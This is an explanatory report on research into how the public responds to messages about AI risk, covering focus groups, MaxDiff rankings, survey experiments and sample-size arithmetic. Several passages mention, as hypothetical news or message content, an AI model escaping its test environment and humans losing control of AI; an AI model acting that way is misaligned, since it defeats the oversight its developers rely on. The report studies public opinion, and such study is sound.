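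FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for progressive campaigners, presents the frames that survived the institute's earlier research. It keeps the plain definition of AI, which now mentions predictions and decisions, and the contrast with human intelligence. In interviews in December 2022, researchers had tried seven metaphors, including steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. The toolkit keeps the metaphor of an amplifier, which turns up the volume of existing bias, and adds that of an echo. It advises campaigners to lead with justice as a value, to name the people who design and use AI systems so that the results look like choices, and to say who holds power over those systems so that listeners support regulation.

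The toolkit also warns against leading with AI as an "unstoppable force" or describing it as having intentions of its own, while Engagious' script includes the threat of AI acting "all-by-itself". Both organisations want the audience to support government action, but they disagree about whether frightening people makes them more likely to support it.

### Jobs, children and dignity

People in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that they rarely connected politics with the risk to their own job. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This complicates the foundation's ranking survey, in which jobs came top among the themes that people said would move them to act. If a paralegal thinks it is her own responsibility to keep up with AI, she might respond to a message about job losses by taking an evening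 course rather than contacting her representative. The paper doesn't give the number of groups or participants, so it is hard to tell how common this view was.

Participants also talked about respect and about being replaceable, which suggests that pay was only part of the worry. Engagious found something similar when it reworded a message. "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in July because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better in August, and slightly higher among liberals. "Dehumanizing" might have worked because it describes something AI does to people, while "dumber" sounds like an insult to the listener. It is also vaguer, so participants could have read into it whatever bothered them most, from automated customer service to chatbot girlfriends.

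Participants more readily accepted the claim that AI would make people dumber when it concerned children. Engagious found widespread concern about AI's effects on education and child development. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports four online groups held in August 2025 with Republican and independent voters in Ohio and Republican and Democratic voters in California. A California Republican was reluctant to say that society would become dumber, but wondered how a school would know that ChatGPT had written an essay. Another participant feared that children would leave school without life skills and depend on AI afterward. Participants in Seismic's groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides.

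A message about work can also offend people who agree with it. One of Diffusion's five recordings opened with a patriotic appeal to British workers, accused global corporations of wanting to replace them with AI, and called for workers and unions to have a say. Survey respondents who heard it gave it a good overall score of 72.2. The Alarmed Populists rated it about ten points higher than the Hopeful Regulators, people who see benefits in AI but want firm rules. The focus groups helped explain the gap. A former lecturer in the first group thought the opening was pandering to flag-wavers, and most people in later groups of professionals agreed with her. A council officer in Birmingham said, "It's written about us", meaning that it was not written for them. A campaign that had seen only the overall score would probably have run the message unchanged. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the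 argument but replacing the patriotic opening with one about workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

### Specific rules and independent enforcers

Conservatives in Engagious' groups grudgingly accepted government regulation. They mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that officials would enforce them competently. One woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

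British listeners responded in much the same way to a detailed proposal. Diffusion's message about an independent regulator began with the safety of the country's digital infrastructure. The average rose by 11 to 18 points in each of Diffusion's six segments of the public between 30 and 42 seconds in, as the message proposed powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. In the focus groups, a man called Gary (Diffusion changed the names) wanted labels on AI-generated images, like those on cigarette packets. Margaret, a retiree, didn't trust the government to regulate "on their own" and wanted it to give experts the power to act. The engineer in one group disliked the word "audit" and wanted to require specific tests, public incident reports and the withdrawal of systems that had caused harm.

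Diffusion explains its results by saying that a good message names who is responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. Its top-scoring message, about making AI companies get consent and pay before they use creative work, did all three and scored 75.4. But each of the five messages covered a different subject, so the test can't show whether structure or subject made the difference. The top message may have scored well just because people think artists should be paid. A fairer test would have compared two messages about copyright, one with a named culprit and a remedy and one without. Engagious' evidence for specific rules has a similar gap, since its summary doesn't describe any group that heard only the general version.

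The United States and Britain differ more over foreign rivals. Conservatives in Engagious' groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some of the men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. In Britain, Diffusion randomly varied whether a question about regulation mentioned dependence on the United States or competition with China. Mentioning dependence on the United States, an argument an American campaign could hardly use, raised support for regulation by 10 percentage points, while mentioning competition with China raised it by 2.

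Engagious' script in favour of rapid AI development fared badly, though an AI company might have written a better one. Participants doubted its promises about health, food production and the economy, and did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Diffusion's message about innovation and growth scored highest of the five after ten seconds, at 62.5, but then divided people. On reflection, the Alarmed Populists lowered their score from 64 to 61, while the Market Optimists, who are friendlier to business and AI, raised theirs from 65 to 75. An advertisement based on that message might do well with people who already like AI but annoy many others.

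### What recurs and what rests on one project

Participants in several projects expressed distrust of AI companies, and they did so across political lines. *Mapping California's AI Tribes* (Stone, 2025) describes a group in Fresno where a retired union organiser, a lifelong Democrat, agreed with a young libertarian software engineer that AI would change everything for the worse and that its makers could not be trusted. When a moderator asked one of the British groups who would benefit, a participant answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Fathom's participants worried that companies would put speed ahead of public trust. Participants in the American and British groups also worried about jobs and called for someone outside the companies to check what they do. Different moderators heard these concerns from different kinds of people, so a single leading question probably does not explain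 them.

However, the projects are less independent than they look. Diffusion worked on both the Californian and the British research, and its lead author moderated the British groups and coded the transcripts alone, with an AI model as a cross-check. FrameWorks, Seismic, Diffusion and Fathom all favour more oversight of AI. Industry groups may have run sessions that found less support for oversight and not published the results.

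Some findings come from only one source. Engagious reports that a real incident made catastrophe seem plausible, and that "dehumanizing" works better than "dumber". Seismic's groups saw retraining as a personal responsibility, and Diffusion's objected to a patriotic opening. FrameWorks found in 2023 that people calm down when they read that AI is not conscious. A campaign that followed every recommendation would contradict itself, telling people both that humans control AI and that a model had escaped.

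## Ranking messages and randomising them in surveys

Focus groups can leave a campaign with more messages than it can use, some of them contradictory. Asking a larger group to rate the messages one by one may not narrow the list much, because the ratings tend to be close together. The five messages in Diffusion's dial test, on subjects as different as copyright and runaway AI, all averaged between about 66 and 75 out of 100. MaxDiff avoids this problem by making people choose between messages.

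### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the Seismic Foundation's ranking survey with 1,063 Americans from five online panels. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, so that over-represented groups counted for less.

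Each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, which makes 60 appearances. With 18 messages in total, each message appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times across all 1,063 people. Picking the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons, because the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the middle two. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Each person therefore made 75 comparisons, some of them repeats, without having to rank all 18 messages.

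The simplest way to score a message is to count the picks:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, a study of how global crises affect social norms, also uses this formula. A message scores +1 if people pick it as best every time they see it and −1 if they always pick it as worst. For example, a message about jobs that people saw 3,540 times, and picked as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times, would score (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or about 0.20. If everyone picked at random, each message would be best and worst a quarter of the time each, and would score zero. Every question also produces exactly one best and one worst, so the scores of the whole list average about zero, however good or bad the messages are.

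Researchers can instead fit a model of how people choose. The model gives each message *i* a number, uᵢ, for its appeal, and assumes that the probability of someone picking it as the best in a set is:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

The sum covers all the messages on the screen. If the four messages have appeals of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their exponentials are about 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09. People should pick the first message as best about 53% of the time, each of the middle two about 20% of the time and the last about 7% of the time. Software looks for the values of u that best fit people's actual choices.

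The worst picks also need a rule. *Prescriber’s Preferences for Digital Health Applications in Mental Health Care*, a German study of doctors and psychotherapists, treats the worst pick as a second step and reverses the sign of u, so that the least appealing item becomes the most likely to be picked. *Iranian general populations' and health care providers' preferences for benefits and harms*, a study of statins that also showed four items at a time, models both picks at once, as a choice among the 12 possible pairs of best and worst. The choice of method may matter little in practice. In *Comparing consumer preferences for sustainable dairy activities among countries*, the simple counts and the estimates from several such models had correlations above 0.99.

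### Jobs first, extinction last

Jobs had the highest average score of the six themes, followed by children. The three messages about children scored close together, which suggests the subject appealed to people however the researchers worded it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect world events helped these messages, and note that the survey took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

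Mental health did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, in the middle of the ranking. The therapist message told a story, while others appealed to consensus or to what other people think, or simply described a risk. Describing the risk worked best for the jobs and children themes. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the tactic.

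Preferences also varied between groups. People aged 65 and over who had adult children especially liked the messages about children and jobs, and women favoured the messages about children more than men did. Even people without children ranked that theme second. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and those about mental health among people aged 35 to 44. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds, although Trippenbach and colleagues' abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

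### What a last place means

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from this ranking that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but one of the six themes had to come last, even if all six engaged the public. Suppose all 18 messages raised support for AI regulation, by between four and eight points. The message that raised it by four might well finish at the bottom of the ranking, though a campaign would be very pleased with that gain.

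Sawtooth Software, which sells MaxDiff software, acknowledges in its help page *Anchored MaxDiff* that ordinary scores don't show whether an item is good or bad in absolute terms. Its remedy, anchoring, adds a line between items that people consider important and items they don't. One way to find the line is to ask after each set of four messages whether all, some or none of them would make the respondent more likely to act. If the existential-risk messages ended up above the line, the campaign would know that people found them convincing but liked others better, though it would still be relying on people's predictions about themselves.

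The survey has no unexposed group to check those predictions against. If the sets were purely random, a given message had a (14/18)¹⁵, or about 2%, chance of never appearing in a person's 15 questions. Almost everyone therefore saw each message, which leaves too few people to show what respondents would have thought without it. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the survey as "experimental validation", but randomisation determined only which messages people compared. They concede that they lack direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations and recommend controlled studies.

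A message's score also depends on the other messages in the list. Cadwell (2013), in a critique of Sawtooth's claims for the method, argues that people may pick one item twice as often as another only because of what else is on the list and how vividly each item is worded. If the researchers had replaced the jobs messages with three dull ones about AI and crossword puzzles, existential risk would have scored higher with the same wording. Cadwell also asks what would happen if an item promised a "reasonable" price instead of a "very reasonable" one. For a message about AI, the equivalent might be changing "could" to "will".

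This makes comparisons between groups easy to misread. Q Research Software's *Anchored MaxDiff* gives an example in which Apple takes a larger share of women's computer brand preferences than of men's. Men might still like every brand, including Apple, more than women do, because the shares in each group have to add up to 100%. Similarly, the fourth place for existential risk among young adults doesn't show that it convinces them more than it convinces older people. Young adults may just have found the other themes less convincing than older people did. Trippenbach and colleagues describe older people as having the "strongest engagement" with jobs and children, but the scores can only show that older people preferred those themes to the other four.

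Judging a theme by three messages is also a problem because the result can depend on how they are worded. With about 3,540 appearances, a single message's score has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 on the scale from −1 to +1, so the choice of respondents adds little uncertainty. The choice of wording could add much more. One odd line about a therapist lowered the whole mental-health theme's score, and three clumsy lines about extinction could do the same for existential risk. Writing another ten messages per theme would reduce this uncertainty, but surveying another 10,000 people wouldn't.

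Trippenbach and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the ranking. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but they remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with the news coverage of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose as well. Searching is a behaviour, so it is better evidence of interest than a choice in a survey. But heavy news coverage of a lawsuit is a much stronger stimulus than a line in a questionnaire, and the researchers call the search data illustrative but limited. Extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's randomised trial in Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a blog post by a tech founder. So Trippenbach and colleagues may well be right about extinction, even though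 their ranking can't establish it.

They also recommend two audiences, Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. Both come from the Seismic Foundation's separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. An algorithm sorted respondents into 20 segments by their answers to 15 questions, and the researchers chose these two because their members were worried about aspects of AI and inclined to vote and take civic action. Those are good reasons to approach them, but they aren't evidence that a message about jobs works better on them than on anyone else.

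### Agreement with anonymous quotations

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, measured agreement instead of preference. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had already warned against a federal law to stop states from regulating AI. The survey combined a national sample with extra samples from Michigan and five Republican states. Respondents read statements by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

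| Source of the quotation | Main point | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser and investor | America must cut red tape so its AI companies win | 35% |
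| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

A MaxDiff score depends mainly on the other quotations in the list, but the Pope's 60% would probably be about the same if the researchers had dropped Andreessen's. An agreement question can also show that a message divides people. Andreessen's statement had almost as many opponents (31%) as supporters, while only 18% disagreed with Altman's. Toscano and Stone conclude that people respond better to praise for AI when it is about scientific progress than when it presents AI as a moral duty.

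Hiding the names was a good idea, since many people would have reacted to the Pope or the senator rather than to the words. But the quotations still differ in length, tone and subject, and most make several claims at once. A voter who wants American companies to win but also likes safety rules can give only one answer to the Sacks quotation. The Pope's statement is also hard to disagree with, because he asks developers to care about justice and life without mentioning what anyone should have to do. Toscano and Stone write that Americans "strongly agree with statements that call for robust protections against AI", but neither the Pope nor Hawley calls for a law in the quotations.

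More importantly for a campaign, agreement mostly measures what people already thought. The 44% who agreed with Hawley's statement may all have distrusted AI companies already. Another 37% neither agreed nor disagreed with Andreessen's statement. Some of them might be persuadable, but this kind of question can't show which argument would persuade them.

### Comparing readers with a control group

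To measure persuasion, a researcher has to know what people would have thought if they hadn't read the message. The researcher can't observe that directly, so they randomly choose who reads the message and compare readers' views with those of a group that, apart from not reading it, differs only by chance.

Suppose 200 people read the earlier message about "systems they cannot control", a control group of 200 read an equally long text about gardening, and everyone then rates their support for compulsory safety checks from 0 to 100. If the message group averages 66 and the control group 61, the estimated effect is five points. Random assignment tends to spread engineers, Democrats and pessimists evenly between the groups, and it does the same for traits the researcher never thought to ask about. The control group reads about gardening so that both groups do a similar amount of reading before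 they answer.

Randomisation works only if the groups stay as they were assigned. If the researcher drops people who skimmed the message, the attentive readers who remain may be more interested in politics than the control group. Similarly, if the message frightens some people into quitting the survey, those who finish will be unusually calm. The researcher should also choose the main question in advance, because someone who asks about ten policies and reports only the one on which opinion changed will often be reporting a chance result.

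When a survey tests several messages, each message gets its own group of participants. Political scientists at the University of Zurich did this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The researchers were testing whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. A ranking can't show this, because it measures which message people prefer, not how reading it affects their other concerns.

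Toscano and Stone included a randomised experiment in their survey. They told each person that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, chosen at random: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Liability was popular with both parties' voters. The random assignment allows a fair comparison of the three positions, but the experiment had no comparison group whose candidate took no position on AI. The only evidence it gives on whether a position gains or loses votes overall is therefore people's own accounts of how they would react, which Toscano and Stone advise taking "with a grain of salt".

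### Before and after without a control

Asking people how they felt before and after a message may cost less than using a control group, but it may not be an adequate substitute. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. It was based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

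Those percentages don't show how large the article's effect was, though it may well have been large. People who have just read about a danger can usually guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it. Others become more worried simply because the first round of questions made them think about AI. Suppose average concern among readers rises from 55 to 63 out of 100. If concern in a control group that answers the same questions twice rises from 55 to 60, the article accounts for only three of the eight points.

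If the two surveys are a week apart and an AI model escapes from its test environment that week, the news could raise concern among people who never saw the article. And if the campaign recruits only sceptics, say people who rate their concern below 30, some of them will have picked a low number carelessly or because they were in a good mood. Their second answers will tend to be higher whatever they read in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes any message aimed at the people who seemed hardest to convince look more effective than it is.

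Asking beforehand is still useful if there is also a control group. The researcher can then adjust for each person's first answer, which removes much of the variation between people. If the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, the test needs only about half as many participants. But people may remember their first answer and stick to it to seem consistent.

### How many people a test needs

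Even with perfect random assignment, two groups will differ a little by luck. The standard error measures how much:

SE = √(s₁² / n₁ + s₀² / n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the answers in the message and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. On a 100-point scale, a standard deviation of 25 is a reasonable assumption. With 200 people in each group, the standard error is √(625/200 + 625/200), or 2.5 points. The margin of error is about twice that, 4.9 points either way, so if the estimated effect is five points, as in the earlier example, the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to nearly ten points.

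Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, meaning that the estimate will be too far from zero to blame on luck. For this, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first 1.96 get it to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and another 0.84 make it likely to clear the threshold four times out of five. With 200 people per group, that comes to seven points. Turning the formula around gives the number of people needed in each group:

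n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

For a two-point effect, this is 2 × (2.8 × 25 / 2)², or 2,450 people. Halving the effect quadruples the number. The last column below shows the number of people needed to test all 18 Seismic messages separately against one control group of the same size.

| True effect on a 100-point scale | People per group | People for 18 messages and a control |
|---|---|---|
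| 7 points | 200 | 3,800 |
| 5 points | 392 | about 7,400 |
| 3 points | about 1,090 | about 20,700 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 46,550 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 186,200 |

The Seismic survey needed only 1,063 people, which helps explain why campaigns prefer MaxDiff. A researcher who cares more about themes than wordings can recruit fewer people by pooling the three messages on each theme. With 2,450 people in each of six theme groups and a control group, the total would be 17,150.

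A small test can be worse than no test. If a message about extinction raises support by two points and the researcher puts 200 people in each group, the test will find a statistically significant effect only about one time in eight. The other seven times, someone may report that talking about extinction doesn't work. When the test does find an effect, the estimate will be at least 4.9 points, more than twice the true effect.

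Dividing a large sample into small groups causes the same trouble. Toscano and Stone report that Republican candidates who support preemption lose favour with voters of both parties in strongly Republican states, but not elsewhere. They split respondents by three kinds of state and two kinds of voter, as well as by the candidate's party and position, which makes 36 combinations. If the 6,200 respondents were spread evenly, each combination would contain about 170 people, and the balance of "more likely" over "less likely" answers would have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The extra samples from Republican states make the figures there more precise than those for other states. The national result on liability is much more reliable because it draws on far more people.

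### Why the best message looks better than it is

In the earlier example of 21 equally good messages, chance alone made the winner look about six points better than it was. Real messages differ, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine. How much depends on how widely the messages' true effects vary compared with the error in measuring them:

expected true lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

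The lead is the message's distance from the average message in the test. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and n is the number of people who read each message. The control group's error doesn't appear because every message is compared with the same control group, so the error shifts all the estimated effects equally.

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of one point, and 200 people read each message. Then σ² / n is 625 / 200, or about 3.1, and the fraction is 1 / 4.1, or about 0.24. A message that beat the average by six points in the survey would probably be only about 1.5 points better. If the average message raised support by three points, the campaign should expect its winner to raise support by about 4.5 points rather than the nine it measured. With 2,450 people per message, the fraction rises to about 0.8,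 so the campaign should expect most of the winner's measured lead over the average to be real.

A six-point lead would be unusual under these assumptions. In a test of 18 messages with 200 readers each, the top message would typically lead by about 3.7 points, and less than one point of that lead would reflect a real difference. Testing more messages raises the chance of including a very good one, but also the chance that a weaker one comes first by luck.

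τ isn't known in advance, but the researcher can estimate it by subtracting the variance that sampling error should cause from the variance observed in the results. With 18 messages, this estimate is rough. The formula also assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, with few messages far from the rest. An argument unlike any of the others, such as an account of a real AI escaping from a test environment, might really be as far ahead as it appears, and the correction would then be too large. The researcher would need to run a fresh test of the winning message to find out.

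A campaign can also combine the two methods, using MaxDiff to reduce 18 messages to four and then testing those four against a control group. To detect two-point effects, the second stage would need 12,250 people, instead of the 46,550 needed to test all 18. Keeping one low-ranked message in the second stage, perhaps one about extinction, would help show whether the first stage had eliminated persuasive messages.

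## Which AI risk messages change beliefs and concern

People who campaign against existing AI harms, such as biased algorithms and deepfakes, often complain that talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in the three University of Zurich experiments mentioned earlier. They preregistered each experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting answers. They recruited all 10,800 participants through the paid-survey website Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

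Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years and how serious it would be.

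The extinction headlines made catastrophe more believable. Readers rated AI's ability to cause existential harms higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. A quarter-point rise is equivalent to one reader in four raising their rating by one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments.

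In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also became more worried about present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the adjustment. Reading about extinction may make a problem such as biased hiring seem less serious by comparison. But the larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, judging by the reported p-value. That range is inconsistent with a fall of 0.42 points, but it includes a small fall.

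Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, and their data support this for individual opinion. Participants in the third experiment still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But someone rating two dangers on separate scales can give both a 9, whereas complaints about distraction are usually about limited resources, such as research money, ministers' time and front-page space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

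### Good news, bad news and longer texts

In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment that used full articles rather than headlines. The articles were a little over 400 words long and laid out like news. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. One group then read about AI's benefits for health, jobs, public safety and education. Another read about its risks in the same areas, including a warning that students might no longer learn to write.

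Participants rated how good or bad AI would be for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on seven-point scales. The article on benefits moved the average rating 0.40 points in AI's favour, and the article on risks moved it 0.80 points against. Views on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks shifted in the same directions, by 0.24 points after the benefits article and 0.67 after the risk article. The risk article also lowered readers' faith that science can solve problems by 0.22 points, while the benefits article did not raise it.

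The comparison is flawed because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skim. The final control group had 1,330 people, and the article groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal in size, roughly a third of the people who received an article are missing from the results, and they were probably the least interested.

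The gap of 1.2 points between the two article groups is fairly reliable, because the rule applied to both. The finding that bad news moved people twice as far as good news is less reliable, because it depends on the control group's average. If that average was 0.2 points too favourable to AI, each article moved people by 0.6 points.

The articles also combined several arguments, so it's unclear which one persuaded readers. In an earlier American experiment, published in 2021, people read only one sentence for or against AI. Even among those warned that AI could "spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of people who read no message. Longer texts may be more persuasive, but ChatGPT also came out between the two experiments, which may have made people readier to believe that AI could change their lives.

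The control group in these experiments had little or nothing to read, unlike in the earlier example with the gardening text. Part of any effect might therefore come from spending a few minutes thinking about AI. Giving the control group an article about AI that leaves out the danger in question would separate this effect from that of the message itself. The survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used such an article as its baseline, a WIRED story about blocking malicious uses of AI that did not mention existential risk.

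### How one test reports 79% and another 20%

Wilson's pilot study, which included the article on superintelligence described earlier, produced much more impressive figures. Each of its 100 American participants, 20 of whom were Wilson's friends and family, read one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 21% said they were much more concerned.

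In a set of 2024 polls, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely it was that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. People then read one of eleven texts and answered again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate was about 24%, and the arguments raised it by only about 1.3 percentage points.

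Wilson asked people to judge how much they had changed, while AI Impacts calculated the change from two answers. Someone who finds a text alarming can honestly say that it made them more concerned without remembering how concerned they were before. They might also take the risk more seriously after reading a good article but still put the chance of disaster at 10%. The difference in questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the texts and participants also differed, and Wilson's friends may have wanted to be encouraging.

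For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

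Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. A third moved to a higher range, 7% moved to a lower one and the rest did not change. The median rose by only one range, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The survey had no control group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote the study, which may have added to the usual pressure on respondents to give the answer the researchers hope for. The audience was also unusual, since it had chosen to attend a lecture on this subject and put the risk at about 50% before the speaker began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%.

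People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 attendees with "a little" prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers would plausibly learn more from an introductory talk. However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments could have led some people to rate their prior familiarity lower than they would have beforehand.

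The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news items instead of texts written for the study. In the first round, described in its *Paper Summary*, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video. Before and after, they listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. On average, 40% moved AI up the list or added it for the first time. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

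The first of these measures is easy to pass, because anyone asked to name threats just after watching a video called "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" will think of AI, whether or not the video convinced them. The Observatory also counted any rise in a person's probability estimate as an effect, and any fall or lack of change as no effect. Some estimates would rise even if people answered at random, and those would be counted as effects of the message. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have that flaw, but there was no control group to compare it with.

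| Test | People | How the researchers measured change | Share who moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's four texts | 100 | Asked afterwards whether the text had increased concern | 79% |
| Existential Risk Observatory's first media tests | 500 | Compared lists of extinction threats before and after | 40% |
| Kestin and Soares' Harvard talk | 89 | Compared probability ranges before and after | 33% |
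| AI Impacts' main poll | 500 | Compared probabilities before and after | 20% |

A campaign could use any of these figures in a funding application, but none of them measures a message's effect against a control group.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a more recent before-and-after test, run alongside an experiment on human-like language. The researchers gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage said that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make it safe.

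Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 to 1 for answers about AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for answers about safety testing. These factors indicate how sure the researchers can be that answers changed, but they don't measure how much the answers changed or show whether the packet caused the change.

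The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed beliefs about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to its content. The questions about control and safety testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so a change in answers could reflect a harder or easier question. The question about society didn't have this problem. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, though they could also have compared them with those of people in the same study who read neutral material.

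### Which dangers people find plausible

The AI Impacts texts that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: people using AI for bad ends, dangerous new tools and change that comes too fast. Texts about machines as hostile or superior agents raised them less. A plausible reason is that people can believe someone might misuse software without accepting that software could have goals of its own.

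Still, with 500 people split across eleven texts, each text had only about 45 readers. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each text's average would have a margin of error of more than four points, over three times the average rise. Wilson's results show the opposite pattern and are just as uncertain. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest for increased concern, at 1.88, and an explanation of how AI pursues its goals too literally scored lowest, at 1.24. With about 25 readers per text, the differences among the four texts were not significant.

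Existential risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but a few headlines about it made it more believable to participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

AI Impacts also included a text that should not have worked. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. It ranked third from the bottom for raising their estimates, which suggests that comparing two answers to the same question is more informative than a rating. Even so, two genuine arguments did worse on this measure than the text about music.

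Asking people how convincing a message is can be an unreliable way to choose messages. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness, then lowered their estimated chance of disaster from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts concludes that the ratings, probabilities and written comments are often hard to reconcile, and suggests that some of the changes may be noise.

### What happens when people hear the other side

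In its first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 polls. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and in later polls the estimates rose slightly overall.

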